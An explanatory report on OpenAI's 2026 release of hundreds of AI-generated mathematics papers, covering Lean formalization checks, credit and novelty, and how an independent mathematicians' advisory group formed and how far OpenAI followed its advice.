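Translating a problem into Lean can introduce new mistakes. One definition in Google DeepMind's collection counted a polynomial as having odd coefficients only if *all* its coefficients were odd. No polynomial satisfied this definition, because a polynomial in Lean has a coefficient for every power of *x*, and those above its degree are zero. Subtraction can also cause mistakes, since 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers. According to *Formal Conjectures*, contributors have corrected 291 such mistakes. An audit of 100 statements found 14 that did not faithfully express the original problem, although only three made a weaker claim than intended. The risk is therefore modest for any one statement but too large to ignore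 when a company releases hundreds.

Mistakes are easier to avoid if Mathlib already contains the necessary definitions. The zeros of the Riemann zeta function govern how the prime numbers are spread out, and one of OpenAI's October papers takes 199 pages to prove that a certain region contains none of them. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, point out that the formal statement of this result is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, so it leaves little room for trickery. In more technical fields, the person or model formalizing the result may also have to write the definitions, and a reader then has to check each one.

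A simpler problem with some of OpenAI's October Lean files was that they did not even state the paper's main theorem. Buzzard counted around 38 such cases among about 290 papers with Lean code, in a passage quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026). For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from partway through the paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, but anyone who saw that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed that a computer had checked its main result.

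### What comparator does

A company could send you a Lean file that compiles without errors but doesn't prove the theorem you care about. Patel (2025), in *Tool to verify a solution solves the actual problem?*, asked Lean users how to check for this, worried that somebody might have altered the theorem slightly or added an axiom. Henrik Böving made a tool for this purpose, Comparator, at the organisation that develops Lean. Rute (2025), in *Does anyone use Comparator?*, urged people to use it on proofs from AI.

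Lean's Comparator needs two files. The challenge file contains the theorem you want proved and its definitions, with `sorry` in place of a proof. You write this file yourself or get it from somebody you trust. The solution file comes from whoever claims to have the proof. According to Comparator's documentation, the tool processes both files in a sandbox, which stops a malicious file from interfering with the rest of the computer. It then confirms that the theorem and every definition behind it are the same in both files, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. A solution that used the mistyped definition of "even" would fail because that definition wouldn't match the one in the challenge file.

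The tool can't detect a mistake in the challenge file. If a company writes both files, the same misunderstanding may appear in both. It is much safer if somebody else writes the challenge before a solution exists, and this is roughly what happened with Navier–Stokes. OpenAI took its formal statement from the public collection of a rival, Google DeepMind, and changed only technical details such as notation.

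Some challenges still need a human judge. For example, a challenge might ask for a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis, in the hope that the solver will answer "true" or "false". A solver could instead submit the Riemann hypothesis itself, and comparator would accept it because any statement is equivalent to itself. The documentation therefore requires an extra check whenever a challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in.

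A good index greatly reduces the human part of the work. OpenAI included a file called `formalization.yaml` with its August results, which lists the main theorems, their locations in the Lean code, and the axioms each one uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* observed that this left twelve statements to compare instead of 249 pages to read. The file gave the review status as "agent-reviewed", so presumably no person had yet made the comparison. AGMAI later recommended both this kind of index and a challenge file in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026).

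### Novelty, credit and understanding

Lean can verify that a proof is correct, but not that the result is new. Checking that requires a literature search. In October 2025, OpenAI mistook published answers to Erdős problems for new ones. Google DeepMind's collection has the same problem. Contributors reclassified 17 statements from a test set of 100 "open" problems as solved, and the solutions to three of them were already in the literature.

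A Lean file also doesn't show whether anyone had tried to solve the problem before. Bloom, who had put problem 124 on his website and moved on, said it had been open for 30 years partly because hardly anyone had thought about it.

Borrowed ideas are even harder to see in a formal proof. A Lean file refers by name to the Mathlib theorems it uses, but most recent research isn't in Mathlib. A model that borrows an argument from a 2016 paper therefore usually has to prove it again inside the file, where it looks like the model's own work. The Lean proof of the August result on packing balls would have been equally valid whether or not OpenAI credited Stephen Miller and Henry Cohn. Francesco Fournier-Facio and some colleagues traced the ideas in the result on sofic groups by reading it "as I would if a human had written it", Fournier-Facio told Scientific American.

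*LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper about a system for formalizing research, argues that when AI has found a proof, the formal version, not the prose, guarantees that it is correct. That is right, but few people could learn much from the formal version. The system needed 3,988 lines of Lean for one Erdős problem and 14,592 for another pair. Formalization does let people use a theorem without following its proof. Silicon Reckoner's *Terence Tao on Machine-Assisted Proofs* reports Tao's view that large teams can work together more easily when they no longer have to trust each other's mathematics. But this also means that a theorem could be widely used without anyone understanding why it is true.

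### What a count of solutions means

The table below uses illustrative numbers to compare two ways a company's model could reach 100 solutions. The last column assumes the company's own screening wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts as correct proofs.

| Problems tried | Real solutions | Success rate | Failed attempts | Wrong proofs that get through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 120 | 100 | 83% | 20 | 0.2 |
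| 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 9,900 | 99 |

If the model solved 100 of the 120 problems it tried, a mathematician working on a similar problem should expect it to solve that one too. If it solved 100 of 10,000, it probably won't solve the mathematician's problem yet, although the company can still find many new theorems by having it try everything.

The number of attempts also affects how far you should trust the proofs. In the second case, the company would announce 199 solutions, and almost half would be wrong, even though its screening was 99% reliable. Formalization prevents this, because the kernel rejects a wrong proof no matter how many attempts came before it. But mass attempts also turn up badly stated problems, which are often easy to settle. When Google DeepMind ran its provers over its whole collection, most of the solutions exposed errors in the statements.

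In October OpenAI said that its internal model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026). The papers covered 372 problems, a success rate of about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed full solutions to only 63% of the 372, which lowers the rate to about 6%. They also cite a rate of 45% for an earlier OpenAI announcement. The choice of problems could easily explain such a large difference, so even a success rate means little unless the company also explains how it chose them.

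A list that an outsider fixes in advance avoids most of this. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 problems that Bloom had picked from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%). OpenAI's internal model might have done far better, and everybody would have known what its score on such a list meant.

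### How long the reading would take

OpenAI eventually released 722 papers. The hours per paper in this table are assumptions rather than measurements, and a working year is 1,800 hours.

| What the reader does | Hours per paper | Hours for 722 papers | Working years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judges whether the result is new and interesting | 2 | 1,444 | 0.8 |
| Referees the proof | 40 | 28,880 | 16 |
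| Learns the proof well enough to lecture on it | 200 | 144,400 | 80 |

Forty hours is reasonable for a paper of about 25 pages, the average length of the August results. At that speed, the 199-page paper on the zeta function would take more than 300 hours. Some papers also depend on others. One 62-page paper proves that no algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, but it relies on two other new results from the same release. A referee would have to check those too or take them on trust.

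If AGMAI's nine members had tried to referee everything themselves, each would have needed about 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of unpaid full-time work. The 100 results that OpenAI announced in September would alone have taken each member 11 weeks at 40 hours a week. Most of the papers would have been outside their fields.

Reading the papers would take only eight weeks if 722 specialists each took one and spent five hours a week on it. But the few people who know a particular problem well may have several of the papers to read, along with their usual work.

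Formalization saves much of the refereeing time. If a specialist who knows Lean needs two hours to compare a formal statement with the intended question, the roughly 290 papers with Lean code would take about 580 hours to referee instead of 11,600. This assumes that the code contains the main theorem and uses fairly simple definitions. Learning a proof would still take just as long.

### Where outside mathematicians were needed

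| Question | Computer check | Journal referees | Advisory panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does the proof establish the statement as written? | Yes, almost beyond doubt | Usually, but they can miss errors | Not without reading it as referees would |
| Is this the question people meant? | No | Yes, if they know the field | Can tell the company to ask a specialist |
| Is the result new? | No | Often | Can call for a literature search |
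| Whose ideas does it use? | No | Often | Can recommend a standard for citations |
| Does anyone understand it? | No | The referees should, at least in part | Can press for better papers, talks and funding |
| How did the company choose the problem, and how many others did it fail to solve? | No | Rarely, since they see one paper at a time | Can ask the company to publish this |

Only referees can help with nearly every question, but they are slow and sometimes can't settle even whether a proof is correct. In 1998, Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture that relied on extensive computer calculations. Twelve referees worked on it for several years and ended up 99% certain it was right. Hales then led a project to formalize the proof, which finished in 2014 and removed the doubt.

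OpenAI had little need for outside mathematicians to confirm that a result was correct when it had a complete formal proof. Its model could write the proof, and anyone could rerun the check. OpenAI didn't need them to report its failures either, because it had that information in its own records and an adviser could only urge the company to publish it.

The company could do part of the work of checking novelty and credit itself, since its models are good at searching the literature. But it had an interest in finding that its results were new and important, and its record by September was poor. A specialist who had spent years on a problem could often have spotted a missing reference or a misread question within hours. Nothing could replace other mathematicians in understanding the results, because they had to learn the ideas themselves before they could teach or use them.

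These jobs called for hundreds of specialists, and the panel had only nine members. The panel could still tell OpenAI which specialists to ask and what to prepare before asking them.

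## What did OpenAI ask for, and what did the mathematicians set up instead?

OpenAI asked several mathematicians about setting up an external advisory board. They declined and, with OpenAI's agreement, created an independent group instead. OpenAI still got outside advice, but from people who could criticise it publicly and give the same advice to its competitors.

### How the group formed

AGMAI says on its website that OpenAI approached some of its members about "establishing an external advisory board". Melanie Matchett Wood told The Harvard Crimson that the mathematicians declined and organised independently. Martin Hairer added that OpenAI had initially contacted only some of the nine members, who then invited the rest.

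Wood describes something closer to a refusal, while AGMAI says the mathematicians acted "in agreement with OpenAI", but the two accounts are compatible. The mathematicians refused to sit on a board that belonged to OpenAI, and OpenAI accepted their alternative. Mathematicians can publish standards without anyone's permission, as they did with the Leiden standards in June, but they needed OpenAI's cooperation because only OpenAI could tell them what its unreleased model had proved.

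Neither side has published the original proposal, so nobody outside the talks knows how OpenAI's board would have worked. A company usually picks the members of its advisory board and decides what to ask them, often pays them, and may keep their answers private. Wood objected to the relationship more than to any of these details. "We didn't want to have any special relationship with OpenAI," she said, and she wanted the group to be able to give any company the same advice.

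If Hairer is right that the medallists' letter prompted OpenAI's approach, the mathematicians had at most ten days to hear the offer, turn it down, agree on a different plan, recruit colleagues and find a host.

The Verge reported that some mathematicians, including one member of the group, found the process confusing, according to a summary on the Ukrainian news site InternetUA. This is plausible, since some members had dealt with OpenAI directly, while others presumably heard from colleagues about a group that had begun a few days earlier as OpenAI's own project.

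The announcements probably added to the confusion. OpenAI and the mathematicians published their posts on the same day. The mathematicians introduced the group in a guest post on Terence Tao's blog, although Tao was not a member. On 22 September Hairer complained that "a torrent of misinformation" had drowned out the basic facts. An earlier InternetUA article had said that OpenAI created the group, and had attributed the group's statement that it had no power over companies to the Institute for Advanced Study.

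### The nine members

| Member | Affiliation | Main field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| François Charles | École normale supérieure, Paris | Algebraic and arithmetic geometry |
| Camillo De Lellis | IAS; Gran Sasso Science Institute, Italy | Geometric analysis and the equations of fluids |
| Timothy Gowers | Collège de France, Paris; Cambridge | Combinatorics |
| Martin Hairer | EPFL, Lausanne; Imperial College London | Probability and differential equations |
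| Nikhil Srivastava | Berkeley; Simons Institute | Theoretical computer science |
| Ulrike Tillmann | Oxford; Isaac Newton Institute, Cambridge | Topology |
| Ravi Vakil | Stanford | Algebraic geometry |
| Edward Witten | IAS | Mathematical physics |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | Harvard | Number theory |

Gowers, Hairer and Witten have won the Fields Medal, and Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society, though he did not join as its representative. The group would be hard to dismiss as OpenAI's friends or its enemies, since Hairer had signed the medallists' letter and Gowers had publicly explained, four days before the group's launch, why he hadn't.

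Two of the members, Gowers and Wood, had already helped to write the companion paper on OpenAI's unit-distance proof. OpenAI hosted that paper on its website, according to the reference list in *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities*, an article from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Wood had also attended the August meeting at OpenAI's offices. Both would have been natural people for the company to approach, but neither OpenAI nor the group has said whom the company contacted first. Wood's complaint about missing citations showed that her contact with OpenAI had not made her uncritical.

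The members are less varied in other ways. All of them hold senior posts at institutions in the United States or western Europe. The group has no students or recent graduates, although the medallists had worried particularly about how young mathematicians would learn their trade. No member is known mainly for formalizing proofs, although formalization was bound to be a large part of any advice on releasing AI results.

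### The reasons OpenAI gave

The first reasons OpenAI gave were the model's surprising pace and the company's wish to prepare mathematicians for what was coming. OpenAI also argued in its post that new mathematics can have many applications, so using these abilities responsibly mattered beyond mathematics. It was already considering how to make the abilities more widely available.

OpenAI also cited the medallists' letter. According to Darth Sahara, the company accepted that mathematicians need to take part in developing such tools, and called its work with the group a first step. InternetUA quotes the post as calling the group a bridge to mathematicians and the wider public.

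OpenAI's surprise at the speed was probably genuine, since a model that did so much within a month of starting its training would surprise almost anyone. But the general trend can't have surprised the company, which had already held its August meeting on the future of the field.

OpenAI also knew about the model's progress before the medallists complained. The phrase "pace of its progress" in its 21 September post links to a section of the Navier–Stokes announcement about the internal model and open problems. Unless OpenAI added that section later, it was already describing the model's wider progress on 8 September, three days before the letter. There is no public record of it looking for an advisory board at that point.

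When OpenAI had ten results to announce on 1 August, it published them itself, without any standing group of advisers. By late September it had more than ten times as many, but it had also been through the Navier–Stokes quarrel and received the letter. The dates alone therefore can't show whether the number of results or the criticism mattered more in its decision to turn to outside mathematicians.

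Hairer's account starts with the letter, which OpenAI itself also cited. He had little reason to flatter the company, whose effort to engage with mathematicians he called "belated and minimal". The most likely explanation is that the number of results created the practical problem and the letter persuaded OpenAI to ask outsiders about it. The letter's influence is much better documented than the problem created by the number of results.

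### Other possible motives

Some people thought OpenAI was trying to repair its reputation. Reece (2026), a software developer who blogs about technology, wrote on the day of the announcement that OpenAI had probably realised it had rushed out its Navier–Stokes result and created a controversy that overshadowed the achievement. He thought the new post sounded like "a good reset".

The timing fits, since OpenAI made its announcement 13 days after the Navier–Stokes proof. The layout of the post fits too. The post is named after the advisory group but opens with the Millennium Prize problem and the roughly 100 further results. This let OpenAI announce its most impressive total yet in a post about consulting mathematicians.

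This motive is hard to separate from the ones OpenAI gave. OpenAI might have sought out respected mathematicians after the letter whether it sincerely regretted its behaviour or only wanted better headlines. The terms are slightly better evidence than the timing. OpenAI accepted a group that could criticise it in public, which is a strange choice for a company that wants only praise. But praise from a group it controlled would have been worth very little, so even a company seeking good publicity had a reason to take that risk.

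After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) accused OpenAI of a related motive, seeking respectability. AHM's *Statements* (2026) said that OpenAI had "claimed to derive its legitimacy" from the advisory group while ignoring the main point of the group's advice. This goes further than the September documents. OpenAI said that it would consult the group, but did not say that the group had approved its results or methods. Still, the association's worry about the effect was reasonable, because many people would see OpenAI's name next to those of Witten, Gowers and the Institute for Advanced Study, and few would read the group's terms.

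OpenAI also had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with researchers. In August it mentioned a programme that gives 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models, and it planned to consult the group on how to use AI tools in mathematical research and teaching. Researchers are less likely to use a company's products if they distrust it, especially after a dispute about what happens to the drafts they enter. No document gives this as a reason for the group, so it is an inference from OpenAI's interests.

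The last possibility is that OpenAI was responding to pressure to slow down AI development. There was plenty of it that month. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published a call for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for governments to impose safety rules. Pachocki's call appeared over the Labor Day weekend, 5 to 7 September, the same weekend OpenAI's agents finished the Navier–Stokes proof. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar appeal a few days before the advisory group's launch.

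The evidence for a connection is weak, though. Pachocki was writing about the dangers of AI in general, and he published his call before the medallists' letter. OpenAI also explicitly excluded the speed of its internal mathematical work from the group's role. When The Harvard Crimson asked Wood about wider limits on the industry, she said she was "not expert enough" to discuss AI systems in general. If OpenAI hoped the group would ease the pressure for a slowdown, the arrangement could only have worked indirectly, by giving outsiders a say in how results were released but not in how fast the company produced them.

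### The terms

AGMAI published its terms on its website. OpenAI gave its account in its post, which Darth Sahara and InternetUA summarised. Hairer added some details.

| Matter | Terms | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay | Members take no payment for the work | AGMAI, OpenAI |
| Support | The IAS provides technical help | Hairer |
| Subjects | The importance, preparation and presentation of results; academic and professional standards; the use of AI tools in research and teaching | OpenAI |
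| Unrequested advice | Members may offer it | OpenAI |
| Public comment | Members may comment publicly on OpenAI's effect on mathematics, and the group publishes its recommendations | OpenAI, AGMAI |
| Confidentiality | Members observe "the obvious confidentiality requirements" | Hairer |
| Membership | The group can change its membership without OpenAI's consent | OpenAI |
| Other companies | The group will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly | AGMAI |
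| Decisions | Each company makes its own decisions and remains responsible for them | AGMAI |
| Pace | OpenAI will not look to the group for advice on how fast to advance its internal mathematical work | OpenAI |

Most of these terms favour the mathematicians. OpenAI can't remove a member who embarrasses it, and it can't threaten to withdraw funding because it doesn't provide any. According to Hairer, only the nine members take part in the group's conversations, so OpenAI has no observer there. The group also promised to publish its recommendations, which makes it difficult for OpenAI to ignore the ones it dislikes without outsiders noticing.

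Confidentiality is the vaguest term of the arrangement and possibly the most awkward. Hairer wrote that, apart from "obvious" confidentiality requirements, the members had signed nothing restricting what they say in public or whose advice they seek. But those requirements could restrict both, and they left the members freer to talk about OpenAI's conduct than about the mathematics they were advising on. Suppose OpenAI told the group about an unreleased proof of a conjecture in number theory, and Wood knew a colleague who had worked on the problem for ten years. The colleague might spot a missing citation in an afternoon, but Wood would presumably need OpenAI's permission to describe the proof.

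OpenAI's post did not make the group responsible for advising on the pace of its research, but it let members give advice that nobody had requested, so they could still tell OpenAI to slow down. They did something close to this on 29 September, when *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. The group still has no means of slowing or redirecting OpenAI's research, as InternetUA points out.

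The group's published terms also lack several provisions that would have given its advice more power. They don't require a company to answer a recommendation, explain why it rejected one or wait for one before making an announcement. They also don't give members a right to see unreleased proofs or records of failed attempts. OpenAI decided how much to show them, and the group could complain in public if it was too little.

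### The case for and against joining

Hairer described most of the objections himself in the post defending his decision. He wrote that the nine members were not a representative sample of mathematicians and that companies could ignore their advice. Companies would also try to use whatever the group said for publicity, and their public relations departments "dwarf" anything mathematicians could put together. Because mathematicians disagree so strongly about AI, any advice would upset a sizeable fraction of them.

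Jérôme Buzzi, a mathematician, raised another objection in a comment under the post, saying that AI companies could easily have hired academic mathematicians to help them meet academic standards "if they had been interested in the slightest". He suggested that mathematicians would do better to organise themselves and work out what the new tools meant for their field.

Hairer gave four reasons for joining:

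1. Companies had been releasing major results with "abject levels of scholarship". If mathematicians refused to tell a company how to do better when it asked, they could hardly complain about its behaviour afterwards.
2. AI was already changing mathematics and raising questions about credit, priority and understanding. Refusing on principle to talk to the companies would not make those questions go away.
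3. A refusal would have given OpenAI an easy publicity victory, because it could have portrayed mathematicians as "out of touch luddites".
4. Having signed the medallists' letter, he thought it would be hypocritical to refuse.

The first reason is the most important because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's motives. Hairer said that mathematicians should answer the question whether or not the company asked it in good faith. A bad motive might even give them some influence, because if OpenAI wanted the group to protect its reputation, a public rebuke or a resignation would damage that reputation.

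However, this influence is unreliable. OpenAI could gain some credit for consulting the group and then ignore the difficult parts of its advice, as the Association for Human Mathematics later accused it of doing. Only people who compared the recommendations with the release would notice. Publishing the advice at least makes that comparison possible, which a private board would not have done.

Hairer's second reason doesn't fully answer Buzzi, who wanted mathematicians to put their effort into their own institutions but had not suggested that they ignore AI. That is a sensible priority for the field, but thousands of mathematicians can still pursue it while nine advise a company. The third reason is a plausible guess about what OpenAI would have said. The fourth applies mainly to those who signed the letter. Gowers hadn't signed it, but he had a good enough reason because he agreed with the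 medallists that mathematics was in crisis.

Buzzi was right that OpenAI could have hired people who knew the customs of mathematics, and it already had. Mark Sellke, Mehtaab Sawhney and Sébastien Bubeck were all experienced researchers who knew that a paper should cite its sources. Buzzi took this to mean that the company didn't care. But employees can't credibly tell other mathematicians what the profession wants, and they may find it hard to object in public when a publicity department overstates a result. They are also under pressure to publish before a rival does. Outside advisers don't have these problems, though they have less influence over what the company does from day to day.

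The group is unrepresentative, as its critics say, and that problem is harder to fix. An elected body such as the International Mathematical Union would have had a better claim to speak for mathematicians, but it could hardly have consulted them all and agreed on a position within ten days. The nine members tried to compensate with a public feedback form, which brought in more than 600 replies by 29 September. The replies came from people who chose to respond, so they aren't a representative sample either, but they gave the members a much wider range of opinion than their own.

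The critics had the same difficulty speaking for the whole field. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics declared that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, replied in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the association's members spoke only for themselves. He said that people had widely mocked the association's statement on social media, and he imagined the mathematician G. H. Hardy asking Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities. But he wanted mathematicians and computer scientists to keep pressing AI companies to behave better, above all on safety and the pace of development.

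Later that month, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for a two-day summit. *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA), recommends "sustained partnerships" between universities, companies and government agencies. It says the mathematics community should guide these partnerships, which should put people first, particularly trainees. Including people from industry may have made that recommendation more likely. Still, the condition is close to what Wood and her colleagues had insisted on in September, when they agreed to advise OpenAI but not to be part of it.

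Joining was probably the right decision. The members gave up some time and risked lending OpenAI their credibility, but they kept the right to criticize its conduct publicly. If they had refused, OpenAI could still have released its results without advice or found more obliging advisers. Accepting the original board would have been much harder to defend.

### How well "independent" and "review" describe the arrangement

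The group is independent in the ways that usually matter most. No AI company pays its members, chooses them or edits what they publish. The recommendations of 29 September are good evidence that this independence works in practice. In them, the group's first formal advice, it criticised the practice that had produced the results it was advising on. It also told companies not to use mathematical results as "marketing vehicles".

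The group had much less independence over its information and timetable. The members couldn't run the internal model, and they learned about its results from OpenAI. They could form their own opinion of what OpenAI showed them, but they couldn't check whether it was a fair selection. OpenAI also set their first task. On the day the group launched, OpenAI announced that the results existed, so it was too late for the members to advise against publicising a total without the proofs.

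"Review" is a more misleading word. The short description attached to OpenAI's post says the group will "guide the review and communication of emerging AI results". This is accurate if it means advising OpenAI on how other people should check the work. But many readers will associate "review" with peer review, and one of InternetUA's headlines said OpenAI had brought in the group to evaluate AI results. AGMAI describes its purpose as advising on the "responsible presentation and release" of results and does not offer to check proofs, so finding any mistakes in the 100 proofs was not its job.

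## What did the group recommend, and how much of it did OpenAI follow?

AGMAI asked AI companies to stop giving advanced mathematical problems to models that outsiders can't use, and told them how to publish the results if they continued. OpenAI continued, and on 6 October 2026, a week after the group published its advice, it released 722 papers. The company only partly followed most of the advice on publication.

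### The survey and the first request

AGMAI drew on more than 600 replies to its feedback form. In *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*, the group said that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its recommendations, meaning the largest group but not necessarily a majority. AGMAI had promised not to publish any reply without the writer's approval, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong the support was. The survey covered only OpenAI's announcement that it had many results, but the group addressed its advice to other AI companies too.

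The group first asked companies to "stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models", meaning models "that remain inaccessible to the broader scientific community". A company could comply by leaving advanced problems alone or by releasing a model before trying it on them. Releasing the model first would let mathematicians choose problems themselves, repeat the company's attempts and question the same model about a proof they didn't follow.

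Capucci (2026), a mathematician writing on Mastodon, liked this opening and the group's later remark about negative externalities, which are harms that fall on people other than those who cause them. The main harm here is lost time. If a company releases a long, badly explained proof of a conjecture that a doctoral student is working on, the student has to find out whether the proof is right, what it leaves open and whether enough remains to be done for a thesis. The company doesn't compensate the student for this work.

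### Papers that somebody understands and papers that nobody does

The group wrote the rest of its advice for companies that were already testing such models. It started from three principles:

1. A company that has produced significant results should release them responsibly and as soon as possible.
2. A company that releases results without any human understanding of them must make sure that understanding follows, partly by paying for the work.
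3. Mathematicians should lead that work, and AI companies should not direct it.

The first principle is compatible with the request to stop testing, because it concerns results that a company already has. OpenAI had held back more than 100 such results for at least eight days, and other people may well have been working on the same problems.

The group then recommended that the usual customs of preprints, peer review and talks apply to any paper that a mathematician fully understands and takes responsibility for. OpenAI's unit-distance proof would have qualified in May, once Will Sawin, Daniel Litt and their co-authors had worked through it. The group wrote separate rules for papers that the people who prompted the model do not understand.

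One objection to those separate rules is that they give companies an accepted way to publish papers that no person can vouch for, which mathematicians would hardly accept from each other. But the results already existed, and keeping them secret until somebody understood each one would have been worse. The group accepted early publication and asked for a lot in return.

### What to publish with each result

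The group recommended that a company first use its own models to improve the papers. The company should search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model had discovered the ideas independently. Under this rule, OpenAI could not have used independent discovery as an excuse in August, when mathematicians complained about missing credit. The company should also have a model rewrite each proof as an ordinary mathematical paper, with a friendly introduction and precise statements, and without "wordy reasoning and non-standard terminology". The group thought models could easily improve the papers a lot, though perhaps not to the standard expected of a mathematician, and told companies to do the best they could.

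The papers should then go into a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. It should give each paper a permanent identifier, so that a citation still leads to the right paper in 20 years. It should also record later changes, because if a company finds a mistake in a lemma and replaces the file, anyone who has used the old lemma needs to know. The group also wanted readers to be able to comment on papers, which is especially useful when there is no human author to write to.

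The group said that for each result the company should publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's chain of thought (the working it writes before its answer), the time taken and the estimated cost. The prompts show whether somebody supplied a crucial idea or only stated the problem. The chain of thought may help with attribution by showing which earlier work the model drew on. The group also encouraged companies to publish the model's unedited first output.

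The group recommended that OpenAI formalize proofs as far as possible and include the challenge file that Lean's Comparator needs. If formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, the group said, OpenAI should state clearly how much of a paper a computer has checked.

Finally, the group recommended that a company explain how it came to use AI on each problem. If it releases many results at once, it should also explain, in a document covering all of them, how it chose the problems and how many others "of comparable difficulty" its models failed to solve. The difficulty matters because a model that fails only on much harder problems is more capable than one that fails on problems of similar difficulty.

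### Funding and access

The group's plan began with publishing the papers. Next, the company would pay for the work of understanding them, with the amount depending on how important and complex the results were. The group wanted existing nonprofit institutions, which already have procedures for awarding grants, to choose what to support and distribute the money, rather than doing so itself or leaving it to companies.

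Alonso's Spanish review of the recommendations, *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»* (2026), gives grants and conferences as examples. Independent control matters here because a company that chose the recipients could draw mathematicians towards its own results, and people hoping for another grant might hesitate to criticise the company.

The last recommendation concerns access to powerful models. According to Alonso, the group wanted equitable access so that science doesn't divide into a hierarchy of those who have the technology and those who don't. Capucci took the group to mean that companies would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models. Equal access would also support the group's first request, since a company that gave everyone its best model would no longer be testing problems on a private one.

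### What OpenAI released on 6 October

OpenAI put its papers in a public repository on GitHub, a website for sharing code and other files. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company had grouped its results into 372 "families", each of which can contain several papers. For example, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 73 papers in 40 families in theoretical computer science.

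Some reports give other totals. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) gives "more than 350" findings, evidently rounded down from 372. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises an article in The Verge, gives 719 papers rather than 722, probably because it leaves out the three that OpenAI had removed by 8 October.

OpenAI said it had fully solved 63% of the problems. It also claimed to have solved special cases of another 27%, or about 100 problems, according to Leech and colleagues. Of the 372 results, 78 are counterexamples and most of the others are general proofs. The table lists a few of the results.

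| Subject | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Prime numbers | The Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, so the number of primes below *x* differs from the predicted value by roughly *x*^(7/8) at most |
| Matrix multiplication | The number of steps needed to multiply two *n* × *n* grids of numbers grows no faster than about *n*^2.25; the best exponent before was about 2.37 |
| Colouring the plane | Five colours are not enough to give different colours to every two points exactly one unit apart |
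| Cutting shapes | Some shape in nine-dimensional space cannot be cut into ten pieces that are all smaller in diameter |
| Fourier transforms | A computer can separate a signal into its frequencies in fewer than about *n* log *n* steps |

The result about the zeta function is probably the most impressive. The function's undecided zeros lie in a strip of width 1, and under the Riemann hypothesis, they are all on the centre line. Mathematicians had excluded only a sliver at each edge that narrows higher up the strip. OpenAI's model excluded an eighth of the width on each side. The Fourier result is a much smaller improvement. Aaronson puts the running time at *n* times log *n* to the power 0.9999999999999, and doesn't expect anyone to use the method soon.

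OpenAI said a single agent had produced almost all the results from a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The Navier–Stokes proof had taken a group of about 10,000 agents. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that the average October result, which used three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, cost between $100 and $1,000. The zeta result was an exception because, according to OpenAI, it hadn't come from the standard procedure.

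OpenAI warned in the repository's introduction that the papers were at different stages of verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". This was more candid than what it had said about its August results, whose correctness it had guaranteed.

### How the release compared with the advice

OpenAI said it had drawn on AGMAI's advice and public recommendations. The table compares the release with those recommendations as of early October. Some of the evidence on writing and citations comes from *oai-math-revised* (Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026), a guest post on Terence Tao's blog inviting mathematicians to help revise the papers.

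| Recommendation | What OpenAI did | Verdict | Explanation in OpenAI's post |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Said it would continue | Not met | It needs the tests to develop tools for science |
| Release existing results as soon as possible | Released them 15 days after announcing the first 100 | Met | None needed |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | Cited some earlier work, but left gaps | Partly met | It will improve citations in future releases |
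| Write readable papers | Published papers that specialists found hard to follow | Not met | It will improve the writing in future releases |
| Use a repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository, with a log of revisions | Not met | It is still looking at community-hosted alternatives |
| Name the model | Called it "an internal frontier model" | Not met | None |
| Publish the prompts | Did so for ten results | Partly met | None |
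| Summarise the reasoning | Did so for ten results | Partly met | None |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average amount of computing | Partly met | None |
| Formalize as far as possible | Supplied Lean proofs for about 42% of papers | Partly met | It will add more as it obtains them |
| Report failures on comparable problems and how it chose them | Said that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems | Partly met | None |
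| Pay for human understanding through outside nonprofits | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes | Partly met | It will give details later |
| Give mathematicians equitable access | Had not released the model | Not met | It is working on a responsible release |

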